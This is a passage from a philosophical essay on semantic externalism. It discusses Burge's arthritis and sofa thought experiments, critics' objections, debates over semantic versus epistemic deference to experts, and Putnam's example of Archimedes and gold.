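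Drawing on Burge's later work, Sawyer gives a more general reason to reject the objection. Finding out what arthritis is and finding out what "arthritis" means are parts of the same project, and there is no clear divide between truths about a thing and truths about the meaning of the word for it. The objection requires such a divide, because it treats the patient's mistake as purely linguistic rather than medical. Burge thought that we normally take what people say literally, even when we know that they do not fully understand their words.

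This leaves open whether the patient was letting the doctor decide what his word meant or simply believed that the doctor knew more about diseases.

### A concept of his own

Other critics hold that the patient has the same concept in both communities, and that it applies to the ailment in his thigh in both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this objection to Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal. Bach argued that the patient's odd inferences are evidence that he has some concept other than arthritis. Crane argued that the patient has the same dispositions to behave in both situations and therefore the same beliefs.

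Crane's argument will not persuade anyone who accepts step 3. Burge stipulated that the dispositions were the same so that he could ask whether beliefs could still differ, so a critic cannot assume that they could not. Bach's argument is stronger because we do infer what people believe from the conclusions they draw. But the patient also draws many conclusions that anyone with arthritis would draw, and he abandons the odd one as soon as the doctor corrects him.

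This last fact counts against the objection. If the patient meant tharthritis, his statement about his thigh was true, the doctor's reply did not contradict it, and the patient had no reason to withdraw what he said. He might have discovered that he was using an unusual concept, but neither he nor the doctor would describe the conversation that way. The objection would also turn many other disagreements into misunderstandings, since people often differ about exactly what a word applies to.

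Burge admitted that someone who incompletely understands a concept also has some other content in mind that more or less captures his understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this admission as damaging, on the grounds that there is little reason to add the standard concept once the patient has one of his own. But the standard concept explains how the doctor could contradict the patient, while the patient's private understanding explains why he looked for arthritis in his thigh.

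Few philosophers today reject externalism altogether, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*. "Few" may be too strong, given the support for internalism in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

### Segal's variation

Segal tried to show that Burge's account leads to a contradiction. His argument, as Buckley reconstructs it, uses the expressions "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints", which he takes to be synonyms, and three principles:

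- A speaker who is minimally competent with an expression and willing to defer to experts uses it to express the same concept as they do.
- Experts express a single concept with two expressions that they know to be synonyms.
- If a rational person, on reflection, accepts "a is F" and also accepts "b is not F", she expresses different concepts with "a" and "b".

The patient is competent with both "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" and would defer to rheumatologists. The first two principles therefore imply that he expresses one concept with both expressions. But he is rational, and he accepts that he has arthritis in his thigh while denying that he has an inflammation of the joints there, so the third principle implies that he expresses two concepts. Segal gave up the first principle and concluded that the patient has his own concept of arthritis.

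In 1978, Burge had already denied that synonyms are always interchangeable in belief reports, which casts doubt on the second principle. Segal therefore constructed a version that does not need it. In it, a speaker wrongly thinks that "coffee" has two meanings. She says that coffee in one sense all comes from exotic countries and that coffee in the other sense does not. The third principle implies that she has two concepts, while the first implies that she has only the experts' concept.

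The contradiction does not show which principle is wrong. Joseph Owens, whom Buckley sets against Segal, kept something close to the first principle and gave up the third. No rational person knowingly accepts a contradiction. But the third principle also implies that a rational person can always tell by reflection whether two of her thoughts involve the same concept, and Owens saw no reason to believe this. He traced the idea to Descartes's view that the mind is open to its owner's inspection. Segal thought the third principle was obvious and the first was a philosopher's theory, while Owens thought the reverse.

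Burge's distinction between concepts and explications offers a way to reconcile the first and third principles. The patient has different explications of "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints", so he can accept one sentence and deny the other without being irrational, even though he can express the standard concept with each expression. On this reading, the third principle is true of explications and the first is true of concepts.

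Buckley thinks this solution creates a new difficulty for Burge. Suppose the patient has an ointment labeled "arthritis cream". It would be equally rational for him to rub it on his thigh in either community. His explication explains his action, and it is the same in both places. If psychology is mainly about why people act as they do, the part of the mind that depends on other people may not matter to it.

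Buckley answers that we can describe the patient's explication only by using words in their standard senses. When we say he thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh, we assume he means by "thigh" what everyone else does. If the two communities also used "thigh", "old" and "aunt" differently, it would be hard to say what the patient believed in both communities. This is a good reason to doubt that his explication is entirely private, but it does not prove that he and his counterpart share nothing a psychologist could use.

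Even if explications explained every action, standard concepts would still matter to whether people's beliefs are true. We can predict from the patient's explication where he will put the cream, but we can't tell whether his belief about his thigh is true without knowing which disease it is about.

### McKinsey's expert without a word

McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the case does not seriously threaten individualism, even if Burge describes the patient correctly. McKinsey imagines Arthur, a doctor who studies joint diseases and understands arthritis perfectly. Arthur developed the concept himself, and his community has no word for it yet. His belief that arthritis is painful does not depend on how anyone uses a word. Burge's patient depends on other people only because he does not understand arthritis well enough.

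Burge can accept the example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person can come to think about a kind in several ways, including contact with instances of it, communication with other people, and theorizing about it. Arthur has had contact with instances of arthritis and has a theory about it. Arthur's case does refute the claim that everyone who thinks about arthritis must rely on someone who understands it better, but McKinsey acknowledges that Burge did not draw such a general conclusion from the patient's case.

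McKinsey proposes that individualists restrict their view to beliefs whose concepts the person completely understands. Such beliefs, he says, would depend only on the person. This would preserve a form of individualism, but if incomplete understanding is as common as Burge thought, the restricted view leaves out a large share of what people believe. Burge also doubted that the remaining beliefs are independent of the world. Arthur thinks of arthritis through other concepts, such as those of inflammation and joints, and Burge held that such concepts themselves depend on relations to a wider environment.

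Burge thought his experiment could also run in reverse, starting with a patient who understands "arthritis" correctly and moving him to a community that uses the word more widely. He claimed that this patient, too, would lack the concept of arthritis there. McKinsey found this absurd. He imagined going to bed on the night when a convention of rheumatologists votes to apply "arthritis" to every rheumatoid ailment, and everyone else hears the news and changes how they use the word. It is hard to believe that he would wake up without his old concept.

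The overnight vote differs somewhat from Burge's reversed case, in which the patient has always lived in the other community. Burge accepted that a sudden change of surroundings does not usually change a person's concepts at once. But McKinsey is right that the reversed case is much less convincing than the original, which does not depend on it. A patient who thinks that arthritis can occur only in the joints already has the idea of a disease of the joints, whatever his neighbors call it.

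McKinsey also offers a different reading of step 1. Someone who says that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh may mean only that there is a disease, arthritis, that the patient believes he has in his thigh. Philosophers call such a belief de re, or about a thing. The report identifies the disease without implying that the patient thinks of it using the concept of arthritis. He may think of it as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". In the other community this phrase would pick out a different class of ailments, so McKinsey can explain why the belief report is true in one community and false in the other without attributing to the patient a concept that he does not fully grasp.

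McKinsey supports this reading with another story. Arthur tells a friend about the nameless condition he is studying, and the friend bets that he has it in his own thigh. It seems natural to say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although no word in his language means arthritis. His community's use of words cannot explain this, but McKinsey's reading can, because the friend can think of the disease as the one Arthur is studying.

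According to McKinsey, Burge considered and rejected the de re reading because "arthritis" occurs obliquely in the report and characterizes the patient's point of view. McKinsey replies that this is the point in dispute. *Other Bodies* adds a better reason, that a report can relate a person to a kind and also specify how the person thinks of it. A patient who has had arthritis for years seems to think of it as arthritis, the disease in his wrists, and not merely as whatever doctors have in mind. McKinsey's reading fits Arthur's friend well, since he has only just heard of the condition. It fits the patient less well, and it would mean that he and his doctor have quite different ways of believing that arthritis is painful.

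### Could the patient be right?

Åsa Maria Wikforss objected that the experts could be wrong. Doctors say that arthritis occurs only in the joints, but they might be mistaken, and the patient might be right about his thigh. The community in the second step could be our own in the future, after research had led doctors to conclude that arthritis can also affect the ligaments. The two communities would then have different theories of the same disease, not different concepts, and Burge would have no reason to say that the patient's thoughts differ between them.

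Sawyer, who reports the objection, answers that it confuses the position of the patient's neighbors with Burge's. The neighbors may be unable to tell whether the patient has made a mistake or they have a false theory. But Burge is telling the story, and he stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. The patient is therefore wrong, and cases of this kind surely occur in real life, whatever the truth about arthritis. This seems right, but it also limits the thought experiment, which shows what follows when a community is right about its word but not how to recognize when it is.

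Sawyer also argues that social externalism does not depend on anyone misunderstanding a word. She relies on a thought experiment from Burge's 1986 paper *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind*.

### The sofa case

The person in this thought experiment, whom Burge calls A, is intelligent and competent in English. He can reliably tell sofas from other things, and he knows what everyone says about them. But he comes to suspect that everyone is wrong, and that sofas are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. He proposes reasonable tests of his theory and is willing to accept the results.

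In the second step, a man called B has the same physical history and experiences as A, but the objects around him that look like sofas, which Sawyer calls "safos", really are works of art or religious objects. Most of them would collapse under a normal person's weight, and people generally know this. B wrongly assumes that other people regard safos as furniture, and he comes to doubt, correctly, that they are furniture.

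Burge concludes that A and B have different thoughts. A has false beliefs about sofas and true beliefs about what his neighbors think. B has true beliefs about safos and false beliefs about what his neighbors think. B's surroundings contain no sofas, so nothing there would have given him the concept of a sofa.

A knows the dictionary definition of "sofa" and doubts it, while the arthritis patient had missed something he could have found in a dictionary. Burge says A "may be a sophisticate". A's mistake is mainly about the objects. He picks out the right things but has the wrong theory of what they are, whereas someone who calls armchairs "sofas" picks out some of the wrong things. For this reason Sawyer credits A with a full grasp of the concept, even though A would explain it badly.

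A doesn't have to submit to anyone's authority either. The arthritis patient gives up his view as soon as the doctor corrects him, but A has heard the accepted view and still rejects it. If A changes his mind, it will be because his tests show that people use sofas as furniture and that sofas can bear their weight. His willingness to follow the evidence connects him to the subject other people are discussing, even though he hasn't promised to agree with them.

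Burge's account of definitions explains how A can doubt one without misunderstanding the word. People arrive at statements like "sofas are upholstered pieces of furniture for sitting on" by reflecting on typical examples. When the most competent speakers agree on such a statement, it correctly gives the meaning of "sofa" in their language. But the speakers are also trying to say what the examples are, and they can all get this wrong. Someone can therefore doubt the statement and use the shared concept to correct it. Burge claimed that a thought experiment of this kind would work for any substantive notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties.

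A person can therefore disagree with every expert about a kind and still share their concept of it. A and the furniture makers can disagree because their theories are about the same things. They point to the same objects and would accept many of the same tests, and each side can say what would prove the other wrong. If A had used "sofa" for some private idea of a religious object, the furniture makers could not have contradicted him, and his tests would have been irrelevant to their view.

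This may no longer be social externalism. A and B differ both in what their neighbors say and in the objects around them, and Sawyer attributes the difference in their concepts to the objects. She thinks all of Burge's thought experiments rest on the principle that the things a concept is about help determine which concept it is, so people's beliefs about those things do not determine it alone. She is willing to call the result "broad physical externalism", where the physical differences include the history of objects and how people use them.

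Burge similarly wrote that social practices help to determine what people think but often "are not the final arbiter", because the agreement that fixes a word's communal meaning can itself be challenged. The arthritis patient was wrong because his community used the word correctly and he did not, whereas A is wrong because people really do make sofas to sit on. If A's tests had supported his view, he would have shown, using the furniture makers' own concept, that they were wrong about sofas.

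## Deferring about facts and deferring about meaning

When Burge's patient gives up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, he may be trusting the doctor's knowledge of diseases, or he may be letting doctors settle what "arthritis" means. Philosophers call both deference, though the first is about facts and the second is about meaning.

Epistemic deference is believing what experts say about a subject because they are likely to be right. Semantic deference is meaning by a word whatever the experts, or the community, mean by it. *Reference without Deference* (Cappelen and Deutsch) describes the two as different attitudes, the first being high credence in what the experts say and the second a desire to refer to whatever they refer to when they use the word.

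In *Deference and Stereotypes*, Moldovan (2016) takes the distinction from the philosopher Keith Donnellan and gives an example in which a speaker defers in both ways. A patient who only half understands the word "arthritis" says "I do not have arthritis" because his doctor has told him so. He relies on the medical community for the meaning of the word and on his own doctor for the diagnosis. If the doctor is wrong, the patient's statement is false, but its meaning does not change.

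Small changes to the example separate the two kinds of deference. Suppose the speaker is a rheumatologist who has not seen the scan of her own hip and takes a colleague's word for the result. She knows as well as anyone what "arthritis" covers, so she defers only about the fact. Now suppose the speaker half understands the word but thinks that doctors hide the disease from their patients to save money. When he says "I do have arthritis", he means the disease he thinks they are lying about, so he defers to them only about what the word means.

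Nobody in the debate objects to epistemic deference. Whatever the right theory of meaning is, people who want to learn about arthritis should ask someone honest who knows a lot about it. The dispute is about whether a speaker must also defer semantically for her word to have its usual extension.

### Experts or the whole community

Philosophers who think semantic deference is necessary disagree about whom people defer to. According to expert deference, ordinary speakers must defer to experts to be competent with certain words, and by doing so they come to mean the same thing as the experts and one another. According to communal deference, a speaker must intend to use a word with the meaning it has in her language. Someone who calls armchairs "sofas" can defer in this way even if her community has no specialists in sofas.

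Kripke held a version of communal deference for proper names. He thought that a name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that starts with whoever introduced it, much as Stojnić and Lepore hold for words in general. Unlike them, he also required that a speaker, when she learns the name, intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it as a name for her pet aardvark, she does not meet this condition, and her word does not refer to the emperor.

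For a kind term, the condition means that someone who learns "elm" from a neighbor must intend to use the word for the same trees as the neighbor.

Moldovan follows the American philosopher David Kaplan in amending the condition to require that the speaker defer to the linguistic community as a whole, because the person who taught her the word may have used it in a nonstandard way. Sainsbury and Michael Tye similarly hold that people who acquire a public concept aim to use it with the reference it already has in their community, and that this does not require the notion of an expert.

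### What Putnam and Burge held

Many philosophers attribute the idea of expert deference to Putnam and Burge. Cappelen and Deutsch cite Curtis Brown's article on narrow content in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as typical. Brown writes that we "defer to the experts with regard to what exactly we are thinking about", and he links this to the division of linguistic labor and the arthritis case. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that the word "deference" appears in neither Putnam's 1975 paper nor Burge's 1979 paper, and that neither philosopher uses the idea in his argument.

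They find two claims in Putnam's discussion of gold. They accept the first, that a person can be competent with the word "gold" without being able to recognize gold. The second is that the community as a whole can recognize it. They doubt that this holds for words in general, because people used the word "COVID" before anyone could recognize every case of the disease. Both claims are about the ability to recognize things. On their reading, when Putnam wrote that a speaker "can rely on a special subclass of speakers", he meant only that she might have to ask someone whether a thing is gold.

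That reading is too weak because it leaves out Putnam's further claim that only the state of the linguistic community fixes the extension of such a word. He used this claim to explain the results of his earlier examples.

The claim does not support the usual interpretation either. On this claim, the whole community fixes the extension, experts are a small part of that community, and speakers need no particular attitude toward them. Putnam had just denied that a speaker's psychological state fixes the extension, and an intention to mean what the experts mean is a psychological state. A defender of expert deference could answer that Putnam denied only that the speaker's mind fixes the extension alone, and that the intention and the community fix it together, but this goes beyond what he wrote. The closest he came to requiring something of ordinary speakers was the loosely described "structured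 cooperation" in his hypothesis of universality.

Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Burge simply stipulates that "arthritis" has a wider meaning in the imagined community. The people who use it that way include doctors, but the argument doesn't depend on their being experts. A proper name would work just as well. Max knows very little about Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. Suppose Alfred's identical twin, Albert, had been named "Alfred" instead and had done everything that Alfred did. Max could have picked up the name in exactly the same way, but he would have been thinking about Albert. The parents in this example have the power to name their children, but nobody in it is an expert on Alfred.

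Cappelen and Deutsch seem to be right that Burge's argument does not need experts, but it is less clear that he had no use for deference of any kind. The patient in Burge's story "relinquishes his view" when the doctor corrects him, which is part of the reason to think he had been talking about arthritis. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) also attributes to Burge the explicit claim that someone who partially understands a term expresses the standard concept because he is willing to defer. That claim concerns people whose understanding is partial but not incorrect, so it does not directly describe the arthritis patient. Still, it suggests that Cappelen and Deutsch's historical point holds better for the argument of one famous paper than for Burge's work as a whole.

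The doctor's correction cannot be what gives the patient his belief. As Burge remarked, the patient could have died before the doctor answered, and he would still have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* describes an interpretation on which the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, even in his knees, until the doctor explains the word. This interpretation is hard to accept because it implies that many people who have lived with arthritis for years have no beliefs about it until someone corrects them.

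That leaves the patient's readiness to accept correction, which he has whether or not anyone corrects him. But Burge gives him the same dispositions in both communities, so this readiness cannot by itself explain why his beliefs differ between them. It could still connect him to whichever community he lives in. Two travelers who set their watches by the nearest station clock follow the same policy, but their watches will show different times if the clocks differ. Someone who thinks semantic deference is necessary can say that it works like this policy, with the community in place of the clock.

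### Which expert?

Even if Putnam and Burge did not believe in expert deference, it might be true. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that its supporters cannot identify the relevant experts. They consider three candidates for "arthritis":

- someone who knows about the disease;
- someone who knows about the word;
- someone who knows about the disease and also has the word in her vocabulary.

An expert on joint disease may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the word "arthritis". Patients have good reason to believe what she says about their joints, but she can hardly influence what the English word means.

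The expert on the word would be some kind of linguist, who knows its history, pronunciation and grammar but may be as confused as anyone about the disease. Cappelen and Deutsch reject this candidate on the grounds that nobody wants speakers to defer to linguists. They do so a little too quickly, since people do consult dictionaries when unsure of a word. But dictionary makers try to record existing use, so their authority comes mostly from reporting it accurately.

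The remaining candidate is the ordinary English-speaking doctor. It would be absurd for Chinese speakers to defer to her about their own word, so each language must have its own experts. But knowing about a disease and speaking a language do not guarantee that someone uses a particular word correctly. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine a leading specialist, a native speaker of Mandarin, who thinks that the English word "arthritis" also covers rheumatoid conditions outside the joints. Her mistake does not change what the word means. Requiring native speakers does not help either, because the best English-speaking specialists might all use a Latin term at work and be careless with "arthritis".

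One could exclude such people by counting only specialists who use the word correctly. But then the word must already have a correct use, so the experts' use cannot make it correct.

This argument is very damaging to the idea that experts set the standard for everyone else. A supporter could answer that no single specialist sets the standard, and that the confused specialist's English-speaking colleagues would correct her. But if all of them used "arthritis" carelessly while everyone else used it as before, it is hard to believe that the public's word would change its meaning. If the public copied the specialists for long enough, the meaning probably would change, but because of the change in general usage. The supporter's view is then closer to communal deference. The argument does not apply to legal terms such as "libel", because a court's authority over them does not depend on its using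 them well.

### Speakers who defer to the wrong people

Kripke argued that people can use the name "Gödel" to refer to the logician Kurt Gödel even if they know almost nothing or have false beliefs about him. Cappelen and Deutsch similarly argue that people can refer to arthritis whatever they think about experts and deference.

Some people who reject "western medicine" want to defer to experts on arthritis but believe that the experts are religious gurus. They still refer to arthritis when they complain about it. Other people know who the experts are but misunderstand what deference is. One thinks that deferring to an expert means endorsing her view, another that it means giving her view some minimal credence, and a third that it is enough to say yes to whatever she says. They cannot all be right, but all of them can use the word "arthritis". Cappelen and Deutsch admit that they do not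 know what deference is either.

Some words have no experts. Nobody is an authority on tallness, yet people talk about it without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could have gone on using the word "quotation". Finally, people can use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis even if they refuse to defer to experts, perhaps because they think that experts are part of a system of repression and that knowledge should come from something like Wikipedia, where everyone is equal.

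The first two cases are less convincing than the others. Someone who trusts gurus may still intend to mean by "arthritis" whatever the real experts mean. If so, she means what doctors mean, even though she would ask the wrong people for advice. Her mistake affects whom she believes, which is a matter of epistemic deference. And people can usually do something without having a correct theory of it, just as they can keep a promise without being able to define one. Cappelen and Deutsch add that the confused speakers may be disposed to act undeferentially, but this makes them more like the person who refuses.

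The other two cases show that deferring to experts is not necessary in general, but both are compatible with communal deference. The rebel who prefers Wikipedia would presumably accept a correction from another user, and people can defer to one another about "tall".

Expert deference could be revised so that speakers defer to people who completely understand the word instead of to experts. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that the same cases would refute this version, and that Burge never divided speakers into those who understand a word completely and those who do not. Burge wrote that notions such as incomplete understanding should carry "little theoretical weight". He could still consistently call incomplete understanding the key to his thought experiment, because the experiment only requires a patient who understands "arthritis" less well than his doctor does, not someone who understands it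 perfectly.

They also deny that deference to an expert is sufficient. If Bob means cat by "dog", Max cannot make his word "dog" mean cat by intending to mean what Bob means, even if Bob knows more than Max does about both animals.

### Deferring to nobody

Cappelen and Deutsch argue against communal deference by describing N. Chomsky, a fictional and less subtle version of the linguist Noam Chomsky. He thinks the idea of reference is incoherent, so when he learns a word he never intends to refer to what other people refer to. His words still have their usual reference, even in a second version of the story in which he also denies that languages exist or that linguistic communities matter.

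Their other main character, Alfred the Anarchist, asks his neighbor about the noise at night, and the neighbor tells him it comes from a newborn called Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke, understands the condition on learning a name, and has trained himself not to meet it. "I mean what I want to mean," he says. Yet when he then complains that Alpha screams too much, he seems to be talking about the baby.

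One could reply that Alfred defers in practice, even if he says he doesn't. Cappelen and Deutsch ask which behavior counts as deferring, and they stipulate that Alfred refuses to do whatever that is and compensates by doing something else.

The fictional Chomsky is the easier of the two to answer. Moldovan holds that the intention to defer is often unconscious and habitual, like the intention someone has when walking home along a familiar route. If so, it need not contain the concept of reference. When the fictional Chomsky learns the word "elm" from a botanist, he presumably intends to talk about the same trees she does, and he can intend this without believing any theory of language.

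Alfred has other ways to single out the baby, since he hears her every night and knows that she is his neighbor's child. Suppose instead that the neighbor mentions only that Alpha is coming on Tuesday, and Alfred has no idea whether Alpha is a relative, a dog or a delivery company. If he refuses to mean whatever the neighbor meant, it is hard to see what he could mean by the name. Even asking who Alpha is would be trying to find out whom the neighbor was talking about. Someone who cannot recognize an elm is in much the same position with the word "elm". Alfred's case therefore shows that people can do without deference when they have their own contact with a thing, but not that they can when other people are their only connection to it.

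### Pure externalism

Cappelen and Deutsch call their own position pure externalism. On this view, speakers share the content of a word because of the causal and historical connections between their uses of it, and no speaker has to defer. They take the general idea from Timothy Williamson, who asked what unites many different events into the history of one tree, one society or one word. He answered that complicated relations between the events, above all causal ones, mostly unite them, and that the events rarely have to resemble one another. In the same way, speakers with very different beliefs and attitudes can take part in the history of the word "arthritis".

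Cappelen and Deutsch say that intentions and beliefs help keep a practice together, but that the role of these attitudes cannot be stated as necessary and sufficient conditions. They see the demand for deference as a remnant of the older theories that Kripke attacked, which held that people must share some state of mind to mean the same thing.

Kripke imposed his condition because names sometimes change their reference. Evans had given the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland but came to refer to the island after Marco Polo misunderstood it. Kripke suggested that later speakers' intention to refer to the island overrode the older intention to preserve the name's reference. Cappelen and Deutsch doubt this explanation, because Marco Polo was confused about what the local people meant by the name and never decided to stop using it as they did.

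They also argue that even if Kripke was right about the change, it would not support his condition. A new intention might break the connection with earlier speakers even though no intention is needed to maintain it, just as someone can switch off a lamp that stays on without anyone intending it to. On this view, speakers remain in the usual practice with "Napoleon" unless they opt out, as the owner of the aardvark did. This reply is strong, and it has the advantage of covering speakers who may have no intentions about reference at all, such as small children and perhaps language models.

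But pure externalism leaves open which causal connections are the right kind. Someone who repeats a foreign sentence without understanding it also has a causal connection to earlier speakers.

### Trying to defer and failing

Moldovan uses such cases to argue that deference is real and can fail. In one, a beginner in English repeats "I have seen tigers in the street today" without knowing what any of the words mean, but intends them to have their standard meaning. Moldovan thinks it would still be incorrect, or at least misleading, to say that the beginner is talking about tigers.

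Burge gives another case. A competent speaker thinks "orangutan" is a word for a fruit drink and says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. He is trying to use the word as other English speakers do, but his use is so far from theirs that we would not take him to be talking about apes.

Moldovan concludes that a speaker means by a kind term what her community means only if she intends to defer and knows the stereotype that Putnam thought every competent speaker had to know. She needs to know the stereotype because we interpret people's words as part of making sense of the people. If a speaker has no idea what to apply "tiger" to, there is little reason to describe her as making claims about tigers.

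Moldovan accepts that a fluent speaker who has never heard the word "carburetor" and asks what a carburetor is uses the word only in the loose sense in which someone practicing the arm movements is playing badminton. This is hard to believe. A mechanic who explained what carburetors do would have answered her question, so it seems to have been about carburetors. The case suggests that a speaker can sometimes rely on the community for almost everything, as long as she does not also have badly mistaken ideas of her own.

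Moldovan's main evidence that deference is intentional also comes from failed attempts to defer. Suppose someone persuades a learner that "clorange" is the English word for an orange-flavored soda without juice. English has no such word, so the learner cannot use it as English speakers do, but he is plainly trying to. Or suppose a speaker has picked up the word "liberal" from both Americans and Europeans without noticing that they use it differently. She intends to mean whatever political theorists in "the community" mean, but there is no single community for her to defer to. We describe such people as trying to defer, and Moldovan argues that we should therefore describe those who succeed as deferring intentionally. He disagrees with Stojanovic and colleagues, who hold that most deference happens by default, without any intention to defer.

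The "liberal" case fits a pattern Cappelen described in 2013, when he argued that philosophers' talk of "intuition" may be meaningless. One of his conditions was that the speaker defers to the use of a word in "the community" without having a particular group in mind. It is not obvious how this condition fits with his later view that deference has no role in a theory of meaning. He could now say that the speaker's mixed causal connections produce the confusion, and that her attempt to defer does not contribute to it.

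Moldovan's cases do not show that speakers have a separate intention for each word. The man who misuses "orangutan" may intend only to speak English and be understood, and this general intention would explain his failure just as well. But the cases create a problem for pure externalism. The beginner's word "tigers" and Alfred's word "Alpha" both have a causal history among English speakers, yet only Alfred seems to refer to anything, so the difference must lie partly in the speakers.

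### Readiness to accept correction

A more modest account of deference replaces the intention with a disposition. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism beyond natural-kind terms* defines semantic deference as a disposition to follow one's community's norms for using words, and to accept correction when one's use clearly does not match common practice. Speakers can have this disposition without any view about reference, languages or experts. The fictional Chomsky probably has it, and so does Burge's patient.

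The same work distinguishes three things a speaker may defer to: the current usage of the community, the current experts, and the nature of the thing itself. Someone who says that an emu is a bird might take it back on learning that other people do not call emus birds, on learning that biologists do not, or only if discoveries about birds show that emus are not birds. The man in Burge's sofa case defers to the nature of the thing, since he would give up his theory only if his tests went against it.

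The disposition also helps to explain why it is fair to judge a speaker by a standard she does not know. A causal history can explain how the word "arthritis" reached the patient, but it does not so easily explain why he was mistaken by his own standards when he said he had arthritis in his thigh. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* proposes that external factors are relevant to what people mean because people implicitly take them to be relevant. The patient already treats other people's use of the word as a check on his own, so he accepts the standard he fails to meet.

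This is probably the best case for semantic deference, but it makes the community's role depend on something in the speaker, which is why Cappelen and Deutsch regard it as a remnant of the older theories. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* accepts that consequence and describes its picture of linguistic norms as "methodologically individualistic". Whether the consequence is an objection depends on what one wanted from externalism. It is not an objection if one wanted only to show that people's words can mean more than they know.

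The weakness of the account is that accepting a correction does not show whether a person is deferring about meaning or about facts. The patient might yield because he wants to speak as other people do, or because he thinks the doctor knows more about joints. Refusing every correction is more revealing. Suppose the patient hears from the doctor, the dictionary and his neighbors that arthritis occurs only in the joints, and he answers that he also uses the word for the pain in his thigh and does not care how anyone else uses it. It would be pointless to keep telling him that he is wrong about arthritis, because he is using the word with a meaning of his own.

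Defenders of semantic deference can say that he lacks the ordinary patient's disposition. Pure externalists can say that he has opted out, like the aardvark's owner. The two sides agree about him and the ordinary patient but disagree about speakers who have neither accepted nor rejected the common standard. Which side is right makes little difference for most adults who talk about gold or arthritis.

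### Experts as evidence

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, people still have good reason to consult experts. As Briscoe said of the gold buyer, the extension of her word "gold" is settled before she reaches the assayer, and his verdict is the best evidence she can get about whether her ring is gold. This fits Putnam's view that later research can reverse a verdict about what is gold, since a verdict that determined the extension could not be mistaken.

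It also becomes easier to identify the experts, because what matters is how reliable they are about metals and diseases. A metallurgist who speaks only Mandarin could not help fix the meaning of the English word "gold", but her opinion of the ring is as useful as an English-speaking colleague's once someone has translated it. The specialist who misuses the word "arthritis" in English can still tell a patient what is wrong with his joints if he knows how she uses the word. A buyer who distrusts every assayer and ignores the hallmark can still say that her ring is gold, and she will be right if it is, but she has given up the best way of finding out.

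## When the experts are wrong: gold, Archimedes and later science

If an assayer's verdict is only evidence about what is gold, the assayer can be wrong, and so can every other expert alive at the time. Putnam discussed a case in which the best judges of an earlier age accept a piece of metal as gold and later scientists conclude that it isn't.

### The metal X

Putnam's example concerns Archimedes, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC, and *chrysos*, the Greek word for gold. Putnam treated "gold" and its Greek and Latin counterparts as a single word and claimed that its extension had not changed significantly in two thousand years, although methods of identifying gold had improved enormously. He then supposed that nobody in Archimedes' day could have shown that certain pieces of metal were not gold, though we can easily do so with modern techniques. He called one such piece X.

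Archimedes would have said that X was gold, and on Putnam's view he would have been wrong. In calling something gold, he was saying that it had the same general hidden structure as any normal piece of local gold, not just gold's superficial characteristics. X did not have that structure, so it was never in the extension of *chrysos*. This answer is realist because it assumes that metals have a structure that does not depend on anyone's theory of them.

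According to the operationalist answer, a kind term means whatever passes the tests in use at the time. *Chrysos* meant whatever passed the Greek tests, and "gold" in 1973 meant whatever passed the tests of 1973. X passed the Greek tests, so Archimedes would have been right to call it *chrysos*, and a modern chemist who denies that X is gold would not be contradicting him. Putnam remarked that this view was popular, at least among students, and seemed to arise spontaneously.

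The operationalist answer does not imply that people made mistakes they could not have detected, but it has odd consequences. On this view, assay offices changed the meaning of "gold" when they adopted X-ray fluorescence, rather than finding a better test for it. A ring that passed the old test but failed the new one would have stopped being gold without any change in the metal. And no one could discover that an accepted test was faulty, because passing it would be all there was to being gold.

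Putnam himself objected that scientists do not use words this way. They treat their criteria as approximately correct descriptions of things that exist independently of theory, and they talk as if later theories in a mature science describe the same things better. He also considered looser versions of operationalism, such as Carnap's. These fit how scientists talk, but only because they would fit any way of talking, and he thought they made it a miracle that scientists can communicate their results to one another. He did not argue for these points at length.

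### "Who's to say?"

Someone who accepts all this about scientists might still ask who is to say that Archimedes was wrong. Putnam replied, "we are (using the best theory available today)". He noticed that some people find this answer obvious while others think it misses the point, and he thought this depended on whether their intuitions were realist or antirealist.

An antirealist regards modern chemistry and Archimedes' beliefs about metals as simply two theories, not as a better and a worse description of the same things, and she doubts that science is converging on anything. If she is right, using modern chemistry to decide what *chrysos* applied to is as arbitrary as using Neanderthal theory. The only non-arbitrary choice would be Archimedes' own theory, and by that theory X was gold.

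Putnam answered that an antirealist is not entitled to this conclusion. Extension depends on truth, so anyone who makes claims about the extension of an ancient word needs a notion of truth that applies across theories, which the antirealist has given up. To be consistent, she should also stop asking whether X was in the extension of *chrysos*. She could say instead, following the American philosopher John Dewey, that people in Archimedes' time were warranted in asserting that X was gold and people today are not, which a realist can also accept.

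This is a good argument against combining antirealism with operationalism, but it does not refute a consistent antirealism. Putnam himself later moved somewhat closer to that position. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, he gave up the view that truth is correspondence to the facts and at first explained truth in terms of warranted assertibility. The history of science also offers the antirealist some support, since today's metallurgists may one day look as mistaken as Archimedes does now. But although she can describe how people stopped being warranted in calling X gold, she cannot say that they found out something about X that Archimedes had got wrong.

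A realist need not claim that today's theory is final. Since Putnam allowed for later reversals, his "we are" only identifies who is now in the best position to judge. X falls outside the extension of "gold" because of its structure. If metallurgists in 2300 discover that X was gold, then Archimedes was right about it and we were wrong.

### Showing Archimedes the difference

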